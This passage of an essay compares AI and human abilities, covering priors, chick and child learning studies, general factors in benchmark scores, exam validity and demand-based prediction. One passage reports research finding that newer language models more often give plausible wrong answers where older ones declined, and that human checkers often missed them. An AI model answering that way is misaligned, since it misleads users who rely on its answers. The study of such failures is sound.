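The scores of o1 and GPT-4o fit Moravec's argument well. Both models matched or beat people at the two later abilities in the table and did badly at the two earlier ones. On average, larger models gained less on most of the early abilities than on the late ones, and they were worse than smaller models at working out what somebody else can see. Li and colleagues conclude that making models bigger won't give them core knowledge.

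QVQ-72B doesn't fit the pattern, because it was far better at working out what people can see than at understanding their intentions. Six of the eight reasoning models the paper lists show this reversal. The averages therefore combine models with quite different profiles, which we wouldn't expect if the early abilities were hard for machines in general.

A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Giving models a short definition of the ability under test raised their accuracy by more than 6%, so some of them had relevant knowledge they weren't using. A high score doesn't show that a model understands, either. Li and colleagues altered 45 of the questions so that the wording stayed the same but the right answer was reversed. Many models that did well on the originals fell below chance on the altered versions, apparently because they had recognized a familiar scene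 without analyzing it.

The models are now old, and the order of the abilities is weak evidence about evolution. Until they are about seven, children usually fail Piaget's tests of conservation, such as knowing that pouring juice into a taller glass doesn't change its volume. An ability that appears so late could depend on experience as much as on inheritance. The data explanation also predicts that the models would do poorly, since few captions mention that a hidden ball still exists.

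### Tests that children can pass

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 388 visual puzzles that need very little language, such as finding matching shapes, tracing tangled lines and counting blocks in a stack. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. People answered every question about the stacked blocks correctly, while no model got more than 20.5% of them right.

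The researchers also gave a 20-question version to children from a single school, 20 at each of four ages: 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds, so many of these skills must develop after the age of three, through brain growth, practice or school. Chen and colleagues nonetheless write that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly.

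Newer results suggest that much of the gap had little to do with missing knowledge of objects. A vision model cuts an image into patches and turns them into visual tokens, which can lose fine detail. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResVision*, describe how fine a pattern is, as the tokens represent it, with

$$\nu = \frac{pf}{s}$$

Here $p$ is the width of a token in pixels, $f$ is the number of times a pattern repeats per pixel, and $s$ is how much the image has been enlarged. If a token is 32 pixels wide and a striped pattern repeats every 16 pixels, each token contains two repeats. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model examined, a simple readout could recover patterns only up to about 0.77 repeats per token. Making the image three times as wide and three times as high lowers the repeats per token from 2 to 0.67, which is below that limit, but takes nine times as many tokens.

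Other information survives in the tokens, but the language model doesn't use it. Zhan and colleagues placed six to 20 objects in a row ten tokens wide. A simple classifier trained on the tokens gave the right number every time. The language model was right at least 93% of the time with six or eight objects, 27% with ten, and never with more than ten.

The proposed remedy resizes each image according to how much detail it contains. It can also let the model zoom in on a region while keeping the whole picture in view. On BabyVision, resizing alone raised the score of another model, Kimi-K3, from 55.1% to 74.1%, and adding zooming raised it to 80.8%. Together they closed about two-thirds of the gap between Kimi-K3 and the adults, without further training.

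Kimi-K3 could evidently solve many of these puzzles once it had a usable view of them. Models have a similar problem seeing the letters inside text tokens, and neither Moravec's argument nor the data explanation covers this kind of problem. Evolution may still matter, because people inherit eyes that they can point at a detail while keeping the rest of the scene in view. The remedy gives a model a rough substitute for this ability.

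Resizing and zooming didn't help with everything. With both, Qwen3.8's score on CountQA, a counting test, fell from 77.3% to 73.5%. Intuitive visual reasoning also remains hard for the newest models. Scale Labs reports scores of 55.4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which tests such reasoning with images and videos.

### Raising machines like chicks and children

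Giving an animal and a machine the same experience is a more direct way to separate the effects of priors from those of data. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University does this with newborn chicks, which are easier to study than babies because researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches.

The chicks hatch in darkness and move to a chamber whose only object is a virtual one rotating on a screen. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see and later try to stay near it. The researchers then show the familiar object from new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another, and record which screen each chick prefers. Chicks can recognize the familiar object from angles they have never seen.

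In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained vision transformers on images of what a simulated chick would see as it moved around a virtual copy of the chamber. Vision transformers start with few assumptions about images, and this training taught them to treat images seen moments apart as similar. They succeeded at the same recognition task as the chicks.

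The experiment shows that learning this skill doesn't require a detailed inherited model of objects, but the researchers did build in the assumption that what was in view a moment ago is probably still in view. They also needed an extra classifier, trained with labels, to interpret the networks' output, whereas the chicks responded by walking to a screen. An earlier study, Wood and Wood (2018), found that chicks recognized objects poorly if they had grown up with objects that changed abruptly instead of smoothly. Chicks and networks may therefore depend on a similar learning rule.

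*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) gives much stronger evidence of an evolved prior. Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised some chicks in a virtual world where objects jumped to a new place whenever they were out of sight. These chicks saw thousands of these jumps and never saw a hidden object behave normally. They still searched as if objects stayed where they had disappeared, like chicks raised with normal objects. A system that learned only from its data should have learned to expect the jumps.

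Researchers can't control what babies see, but they can record part of it. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six and 25 months, about 1% of his waking life. They trained a network to match video frames with the words spoken at the time, then tested whether it could pick which of four pictures showed, for example, a ball. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7%.

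A general learning method can therefore connect some words with objects using one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of how words work. But the network was much less accurate on pictures from outside the child's home, getting 34.7% right. It also received written transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound. The child's own priors also helped shape the video, since he chose where to look.

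Larger collections of children's head-camera video haven't made the problem easy. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) tests models trained on such video with the babies' own, often incoherent, speech removed. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* reports that the project used about 1,000 hours of recordings and that models did worse than expected with such untidy data. The article also describes a new kind of model, built by a Stanford team led by Michael Frank, that learned more about cause and effect from a single child's video. If that result holds up, how a system learns matters as well as the data it learns from.

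The BabyLM challenge does something similar for text. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence, while commercial models train on trillions. In the first round, in 2023, the best entries scored higher on the challenge's tests, many of which concerned grammar, than some models trained on trillions of words. General networks can therefore learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, without the inherited grammar that some linguists have proposed.

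But entrants had matched children's exposure to language only in the number of words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that entries which used more computation generally did better, often by training on the same text many times. No entry that combined text with images beat the organizers' baseline models. The 2025 round limited entrants to ten passes through the data, which is closer to a child's experience but still more repetition than a child gets.

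These experiments suggest that priors matter more for some abilities than others. Chicks expect hidden objects to stay where they are regardless of what they have seen, while a network can learn basic object recognition and much of grammar from limited experience. DonanımHaber reports no comparable success in understanding the physical world, and cites the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum's view that models still don't acquire common sense the way babies do.

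### Skills too recent for evolution

Ilya Sutskever thinks explanations based on evolved priors miss something more important. In his interview with Patel, he accepts that evolution may have helped people a lot with vision, hearing and movement. He remembers recognizing cars well enough for driving when he was five, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and seen little variety. Teenagers can then learn to drive in about ten hours.

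He argues that an evolved prior could explain why people learn ancient skills quickly and reliably, but that no prior for mathematics or programming can explain why people learn them just as well, because these skills hardly existed until recently. He concludes that people may simply have "better machine learning, period". Models already beat the average person at language, mathematics and code, but he thinks people are still much better at learning them.

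The argument depends on people learning these skills well, and many don't. *Failure Rates in Introductory Programming Revisited* (Watson and Li, 2014) found that about a third of students failed or dropped out of introductory programming courses. Children need years of daily lessons to learn mathematics. People who become good programmers may need far fewer examples than a model, but they are a selected group. Averaging over everybody would make human learning look less robust.

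If people learn well because of how their brains work, they inherit that advantage, so it is also an evolved prior in the broad sense. Sutskever is in effect claiming that the important priors are general ones that help with almost anything. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), cites a related proposal by Cantlon and Piantadosi that human intelligence arose from a greater capacity to process information. It also raises the question of whether AI should instead begin with built-in concepts of space, time and quantity.

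Sutskever suggests that one general prior could be emotion. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A learner driver who feels unsafe gets this kind of signal immediately, without waiting for a crash or an examiner's verdict. He recalls a case in which brain damage left a man without emotions. The man could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever thinks that because emotions are fairly simple, they can be useful in situations our ancestors never faced. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers believe, in which case people would have more computing power as well as a better way of learning.

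Newer models have weakened part of the case he made in November 2025. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn the rules of a new game efficiently. But Astra had already had an enormous amount of training, and learning the rules of a game is different from learning a whole subject such as mathematics.

### Skills that fit the brain

Evolution may help people with recent skills even if it never prepared them for these. In *Language as Shaped by the Brain* (2008), Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argue that languages adapted to people's brains rather than the other way round. Languages change much faster than genes, so genes could hardly adapt to them. But children pass on the words and constructions they manage to learn, and the rest disappear. Over many generations, a language comes to suit the memory and habits of thought children already have.

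Kirby, Cornish and Smith reproduced this process in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008). They invented random names for 27 pictures of moving coloured shapes and taught a volunteer some of the names. The volunteer's answers for all the pictures, mistakes included, became the language for the next volunteer, and this continued for ten generations. The languages became easier to learn and more systematic, although nobody was trying to improve them. In a version where they removed duplicate names, parts of words came to stand for colours, shapes or movements.

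The same reply applies to mathematics and programming. People have replaced clumsy notations with clearer ones, and teachers keep the explanations that students understand. Such inventions could draw on evolved abilities through neuronal recycling, in which new skills take over older brain circuits. A number line, for instance, lets people do arithmetic using positions on a line. On this account, people learn these skills quickly because earlier generations adapted the skills to human learners, so the skills' recent origin does not show that people learn better in general.

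Stefik and Siebert (2013) found some support for this in *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax*. Beginners who used Perl or Java, two established programming languages, wrote code no more accurately than beginners who used a language with randomly chosen keywords. Beginners who used Python or Ruby were more accurate. People therefore learn a notation faster when it suits them, but a notation can become popular without suiting beginners.

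However, culture can't redesign everything. Clearer notation may make a proof easier to follow, but it can't change which results are true, and people still learn many mathematical results that contradict intuition. Models learn from the same textbooks and programming languages, so they also benefit from cultural redesign, except where it suits only human brains.

One way to test whether people rely on prior knowledge in a task is to remove its familiar features and see whether they still learn quickly. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a simple game with ladders, keys and enemies. They changed the game's appearance but kept its structure, for example by replacing the objects with plain coloured blocks. People finished the original in about two minutes but needed more than 20 when nearly everything familiar was disguised.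 A large part of their speed therefore came from what they already knew or expected. The experiment doesn't show how much of that was inherited, because all the players had years of experience with objects and many had played other games.

A stronger test could reverse Kirby's experiment by passing an invented notation through many generations of language models, so that it came to suit models instead of people. Researchers could then teach new models and people both this notation and one that had passed through generations of people, using the same number of examples for each group. If people learned both notations from fewer examples than the models did, that would support Sutskever's explanation. If each group did better with the notation shaped by its own kind, that would favour Christiansen and Chater's.

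## Can one ability be predicted from another?

Mineault and colleagues point out that a novice programmer given the chess-app task might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least check that the finished app did what it was supposed to do. The models made the pieces draggable but didn't do this check. This is surprising because a person with the harder skill nearly always has the easier one too. Whether we can predict one of a model's abilities from another depends on how its abilities are correlated, and that differs between people, other animals and machines.

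### Why people's test scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it in many populations and with many kinds of test. It is only a tendency, so plenty of people with large vocabularies are poor at mental rotation.

Researchers measure its strength with factor analysis or the similar principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted total of all the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives its usual share in human tests as 40% to 60% of the variance. If there are $k$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, the share is

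$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the first principal component explains 46% of the variance in standardized scores. It would explain only 10% if the ten tests were unrelated. With three unrelated tests it would explain 33%, so a large share is weak evidence that abilities are related when there are few tests.

Spearman explained the correlations between tests by a single common cause, which he called $g$. If each test score depends partly on $g$ and partly on something specific to that test, two tests correlate to the extent that both depend on $g$. Tests that correlate 0.8 and 0.7 with $g$ will correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with each other. Researchers have proposed that $g$ is mental energy, the speed of the nervous system or the efficiency of a particular brain network. One piece of evidence for $g$ is that general factors from independently designed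 sets of tests correlate above 0.95, but this shows only that the different sets arrive at the same total. Krakauer separates the total, which is a statistical fact, from the claim that one capacity causes the correlations. The total could summarize test scores without causing them, as a price index summarizes prices.

In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) explain the correlations between test scores without assuming a common cause. Each test uses several mental processes. Some of these, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions, are used in almost every test, while others deal only with words or only with shapes. A person needs every process that a question involves, so one weak process limits the result however good the others are.

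Suppose the general processes work 50% of the time for one person and 90% for another, and that both people's verbal and spatial processes work 90% of the time. If the chances multiply, the first person gets 45% of both word puzzles and shape puzzles right, and the second gets 81% of both. The scores rise together even if verbal and spatial processes are unrelated. Perfect verbal processes would raise the first person's score on word puzzles only to 50%. The theory therefore predicts stronger correlations among people whose general processes are weak. Several studies have found this pattern, but others have not.

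Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose instead that abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A larger vocabulary, for instance, makes it easier to follow an argument, and following arguments teaches new words. They borrowed an equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

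Here $x_i$ is the current level of ability $i$, and $dx_i/dt$ is the speed at which it is growing. $a_i$ sets how fast that ability grows in general. $K_i$ is the level it would reach without any help, which depends on a child's genes and surroundings. The first term describes growth that slows down and stops as $x_i$ approaches $K_i$. The second term adds the help from every other ability, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Growth stops when

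$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

If two abilities help each other with a strength of $M = 0.2$, a child whose limits are 10 and 10 ends up at 12.5 in both. A second child, whose limits are 10 and 20, ends up at 14.6 and 22.9, and so does better than the first child on the first ability despite having the same limit for it. If the two limits are unrelated across a large group of children and vary equally, the final levels will still correlate at $2M/(1+M^2)$, or 0.38.

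All three explanations can produce the same correlations, so we can't use the correlations to determine which is right. Following people over time is more informative. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning*, tested 785 adolescents and young adults twice. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary, as mutual support predicts. However, training people's working memory doesn't seem to improve their reasoning or reading, which is evidence against mutual support. A few weeks of training may be too short to show an effect that normally builds up over years.

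### Weaker links in other animals

In other animals, one ability predicts another much less well. *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, an animal's score on one test accounts for about 3% of the variance in another. If ten tests all correlated at this level, their first component would explain 27% of the variance, well below the human range.

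Part of the difference may come from noisy tests. A person can answer 50 questions in an hour, but a wild bird may complete only a few trials and may be hungry or frightened that day. If half the variance in each test's scores is noise, an underlying correlation of 0.37 will appear as 0.185. Other influences raise the correlation. A bold or hungry animal may do better on every test that involves approaching a strange device for food, whatever its cognitive abilities.

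Poirier and colleagues also warn that factor analysis can produce spurious general factors when researchers misapply it. Many animal studies use only a handful of tests, which guarantees a fairly large first component. Some species, including mice, show evidence of a general factor, but the average correlation is too weak to confidently predict one of an individual's abilities from another. If one jay finds hidden food faster than another, we have little reason to expect it to be better at telling colours apart.

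### One factor across many models

Researchers have also applied factor analysis to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with psychology "mathematical (rather than cognitive)", meaning the method works on any table of scores, whatever produced them.

In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a general factor in the benchmark scores of 591 models. The benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average. They also looked for separate factors like those in human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure didn't fit. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) analyzed 77 models in *Observational Scaling Laws*. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*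 (2026) covered 156 models, and Krakauer analyzed a smaller set.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance in the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The general factor is therefore stronger in language models than in people, even though language models are known for their uneven abilities. Much of this difference comes from the choice of models. The samples include small old models and large new ones, which is like testing toddlers and adults together. The adults would do better at almost everything, so scores on different tests would be strongly correlated.

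Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for model size. This goes further than the evidence he summarizes, because the number of weights explained only 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's factor. Newer models also improve for other reasons, such as better training data. Krakauer adjusted for improvement over time by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date. The share of variance explained by the first component then fell from 90% to 77%, which is still very high.

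Ruan and colleagues used such factors to make predictions. They summarized each model's benchmark results with three numbers, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and estimated its score on another task as

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1s_1+w_2s_2+w_3s_3)}}$$

The weights $w$ come from the results of models already tested on the new task. The formula turns any total into a predicted score between 0 and 1, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Within a family of models, the three numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The researchers used only the weaker models' results to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks, and these predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power or size alone.

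*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor, but it didn't explain all the correlations between test scores. Models that did better on a common-sense test than their general level predicted tended to do worse on a test of popular misconceptions.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is now breaking up as developers specialize. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He concedes that he can't confirm this statistically. The evidence is even weaker than that, because with only four models, completely unrelated scores would give a first component of roughly 60% on average. The later models also scored close to full marks on some of the benchmarks, which leaves little room for them to differ.

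He also removed the general factor from the scores and found that the remainders mostly had negative correlations, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor. But his five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that factor, so removing it forces each model's remainders to add up to nearly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

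### Five models with the same gap

Test scores can show a strong general factor even when individual models are very uneven. In this invented example, five models take a chemistry test and a clock-reading test, scored in per cent.

| Model (invented figures) | Chemistry | Clock reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 66 | 25 | 41 |
| C | 73 | 33 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| E | 88 | 48 | 40 |

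The correlation between the chemistry and clock-reading scores is 0.999, yet every model scores about 40 points lower on clock reading. Correlation depends on how far each score is from the average for its test, so adding 40 points to every clock score would not change the correlation.

Based on the table, a sixth model of the same kind that scores 84 in chemistry should score about 44 in clock reading. We can predict this only because five similar models have taken both tests. Without their clock-reading scores, a score of 84 in chemistry would be just as compatible with 10 or 95 in clock reading. We also can't use a general factor across existing benchmarks to predict how a model will do on a new kind of task.

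The prediction also depends on the sixth model being similar to the other five, which it may not be. Suppose instead that its developer trained it on a million pictures of clocks, and it scores 73 in chemistry and 90 in clock reading. The correlation across all six models would then fall to 0.38.

The ADeLe Team, researchers who favour a different method of evaluation, also warn that factor analysis can't detect an ability that all the models in a sample have, or a weakness they all share, because it relies on differences between models. They argue that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their profiles are jagged. But a single factor puts the five invented models in order, and every one of them is jagged, so both can be true, at least if "underlying abilities" means the factors that separate one model from another.

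Real scores show a similar pattern. In the results Wu and colleagues collected, models' scores on formal tests and their match with people's judgments have both risen over time, but the gap between the two has widened.

The same arithmetic applies to people. We can guess that a chemist can read a clock mainly because almost every adult can, not because of the positive manifold. We learn what nearly everybody can do from a lifetime among other people, and that changes little from decade to decade. We have no comparable knowledge of models, and whatever we learn about them may be out of date within months.

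The Yale Review states that one kind of skill can often predict similar skills in people but not in AI. This is right about guessing from one good answer that the next will be good, but wrong about predicting which of two models will do better. A model's rank on one benchmark is usually a better guide to its rank on another than a person's rank on one test is to their rank on another.

### How people misjudge models

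People have to guess what a model can do when they decide which tasks to give it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, covering 79 tasks, of people judging where else a model might succeed after seeing it succeed or fail at one thing. A program could predict these judgments, so people generalize in consistent ways, but the models often don't fit the pattern people expect. When mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can therefore do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it.

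Suppose a weak model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and a strong one 80. The weak model makes obvious mistakes, so people are careful and trust it with only 40 questions, of which it gets 38 right. The strong model impresses them, so they trust it with 90, of which it gets 76 right. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one, the strong model scores 62 and the weak one 36. If a wrong answer loses ten points, the strong model scores −64 and the weak one 18.

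A language model that solves hard problems may still fail easier ones of the same kind, although we would usually trust a person who solved the hard ones to manage the easy ones. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested this assumption with several families of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging data. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, but no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to rely on every answer. Larger models had improved mostly on the hard questions and were still not fully reliable on the easy ones.

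Zhou and colleagues also found that earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers frequently missed these mistakes. The models in the study are now several generations old, and error rates on such questions have fallen a lot, but even the best model made some mistakes on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam.

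### Exams made for people

Examiners have to guess at abilities they haven't tested, because no exam can cover everything a candidate will have to do later. They pick a few questions that people are unlikely to get right without understanding the subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. If the questions catch all of those misunderstandings, a person who passes must understand the subject. The same questions can test a language model's understanding only if it misunderstands things in the same ways people do.

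Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it had to recognize examples of it, produce one or edit one. The researchers scored failures on a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means doing no better than chance. The average was 0.55 for recognizing examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. For a yes-or-no question, 0.55 corresponds to about 72% correct.

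In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that it didn't. A person who could explain the scheme and hear the mistake would be very unlikely to make it. All seven models are from early 2025 or before, so the failure rates are out of date, but the argument about exams doesn't depend on them.

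Bayes' rule shows why passing an exam can be stronger evidence of understanding for a person than for a model. Suppose that 60% of human candidates understand a subject, and that 90% of those pass but only 5% of the others do. Of every 1,000 candidates, 540 pass with understanding and 20 pass without it, so a candidate who passes has a 96% chance of understanding the subject. Now suppose that a model also has a 60% chance of understanding the subject and a 90% chance of passing if it does, but that it would pass 80% of the time without understanding because it has read thousands of similar answers. If the model passes, the chance that it understands is only 63%.

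A model can also use clues that no examiner has thought of. The Yale Review describes a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones in photographs. It had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer, because doctors had often measured the malignant lesions. A medical student would be unlikely to pass a test by looking for rulers, so nobody would think to design the test to prevent it.

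Small changes to the questions can expose such shortcuts. In a 2025 study, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to ordinary word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. All the models tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. Getting the original right was much weaker evidence that a model could do the altered version than it would be for a person.

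Human exams are still useful for comparing models, such as checking whether one is better than another or has improved since last year. They are much less suitable for deciding whether a model is ready for professional work. Employers can rely on exam marks to predict how people will perform because they have seen many candidates with good marks do the job. To rely on a model's marks in the same way, they would need similar evidence about models.

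### Scoring tasks by their demands

Predicting performance on one task from performance on another goes wrong partly because names like "reasoning" cover very different tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue that we can predict a model's results if we first score each question for what it demands. Their method, ADeLe, uses 18 scales: eleven for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five for fields of knowledge, and two for how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

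Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with written descriptions and examples for every level. One example is a puzzle in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and human raters checked a sample of its ratings.

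The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate its success at level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, they excluded questions that demanded more than 3 on any other scale, so that failures were less likely to be due to another demand. The results form a profile that can be compared with the demands of a new question. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because its second ability is too low.

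Unlike a factor from factor analysis, this profile doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample. It also helps explain the old disagreement over whether models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another that demands more. Benchmark names are a poor guide to what the benchmarks test. *ADeLe* compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those they actually measured, and nine got a validity score of 0%.

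Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model. Each program estimated the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's 18 demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer would be to guess. They judged each program by its AUROC, the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. Predicting the model's average success rate for every question also scores 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between questions.

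| AUROC | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 models (weighted average) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

A large language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question did equally well on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, its AUROC fell to 0.69, and that of a simpler program based on the words in the question fell to 0.48. Demand ratings therefore predict success on new material better than either alternative. But an AUROC of 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks still means that the program using demand ratings puts one pair in four in the wrong order, and these benchmarks are the closest of the three tests to what users face in practice.

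Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The nearest figures in the 2025 preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks. AUROC does not measure the share of predictions that are correct, so the preprint's figures are safer to rely on.

The reasoning models lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the collection contains few very hard questions. The strongest model, o1, got 84% of the questions right, which leaves few failures to learn from, and newer models would presumably leave fewer. The researchers plan to extend the scales beyond level 5 and add harder questions. They also had only about 300 questions for estimating how well models understand other minds, and the scales don't yet cover images or robots.

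Predictions based on the scales can fail when a question is difficult in a way the scales leave out. The scales describe difficulty in terms that people understand, and none of them covers how a question splits into tokens. Counting the r's in "strawberry" would probably get a low rating on every scale, so a program that relied on the ratings would have wrongly predicted that early models could do it.

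## Do separate failures show separate mechanisms?

A model that solves chemistry problems but misreads clocks may not be using different parts for the two jobs. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking, have argued for decades about whether such differences show separate mechanisms. They call it a dissociation when one ability fails while another is spared, and a single dissociation is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee. Somebody with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run, because both use the knee but running demands more of it.

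A double dissociation is stronger evidence. If one patient loses ability A and keeps B, while another loses B and keeps A, a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases. The simplest explanation is that A and B depend on at least partly different brain regions.

### Two patients who read differently

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a classic pair of patients. KT could read all regular words and made-up words, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint". WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have two routes for reading aloud, one that looks up whole words and another that turns letters into sounds by rule. In their view, KT had to sound everything out because the first route was damaged, while damage to the second meant WB couldn't pronounce unfamiliar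 words.

Opposite cases can still mislead if the patients have different amounts of damage. Suppose a lightly damaged patient scores 70% on task A and 90% on task B, and a badly damaged one scores 40% on A and 20% on B. Damage to a single system could produce both results if light damage affects task A more and heavy damage affects task B more. We can suspect this here because the first patient does better on both tasks. This explanation doesn't fit KT and WB, because KT was far better than WB at reading made-up words, while WB was apparently far better than KT at reading irregular ones.

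### Plaut's objection

The psychologist David Plaut raised a deeper problem in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). He studied an artificial network that had learned to pronounce 40 written words by first working out their meanings. Activity passed from the letters to 98 features of meaning, and "clean-up" connections then corrected errors in the meaning. Concrete words such as "rope" had more of these features than abstract words such as "role".

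Plaut's network mostly lost abstract words when he removed connections leading from the letters, and mostly lost concrete words when he removed clean-up connections. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words have many features, so they benefited more from the clean-up connections and depended less on the direct connections from the letters. Patients show the same two patterns. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% and 67%. By the usual reasoning, the brain should have separate parts for abstract and concrete words, but Plaut's network produced both patterns even though both kinds of word used all its connections, to different degrees.

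Bullinaria thinks this dispute is partly about what counts as a module. Plaut damaged two sets of connections that have different functions, so the double dissociation correctly indicated separate parts. But it would be wrong to assume that each part handles one of the two kinds of word.

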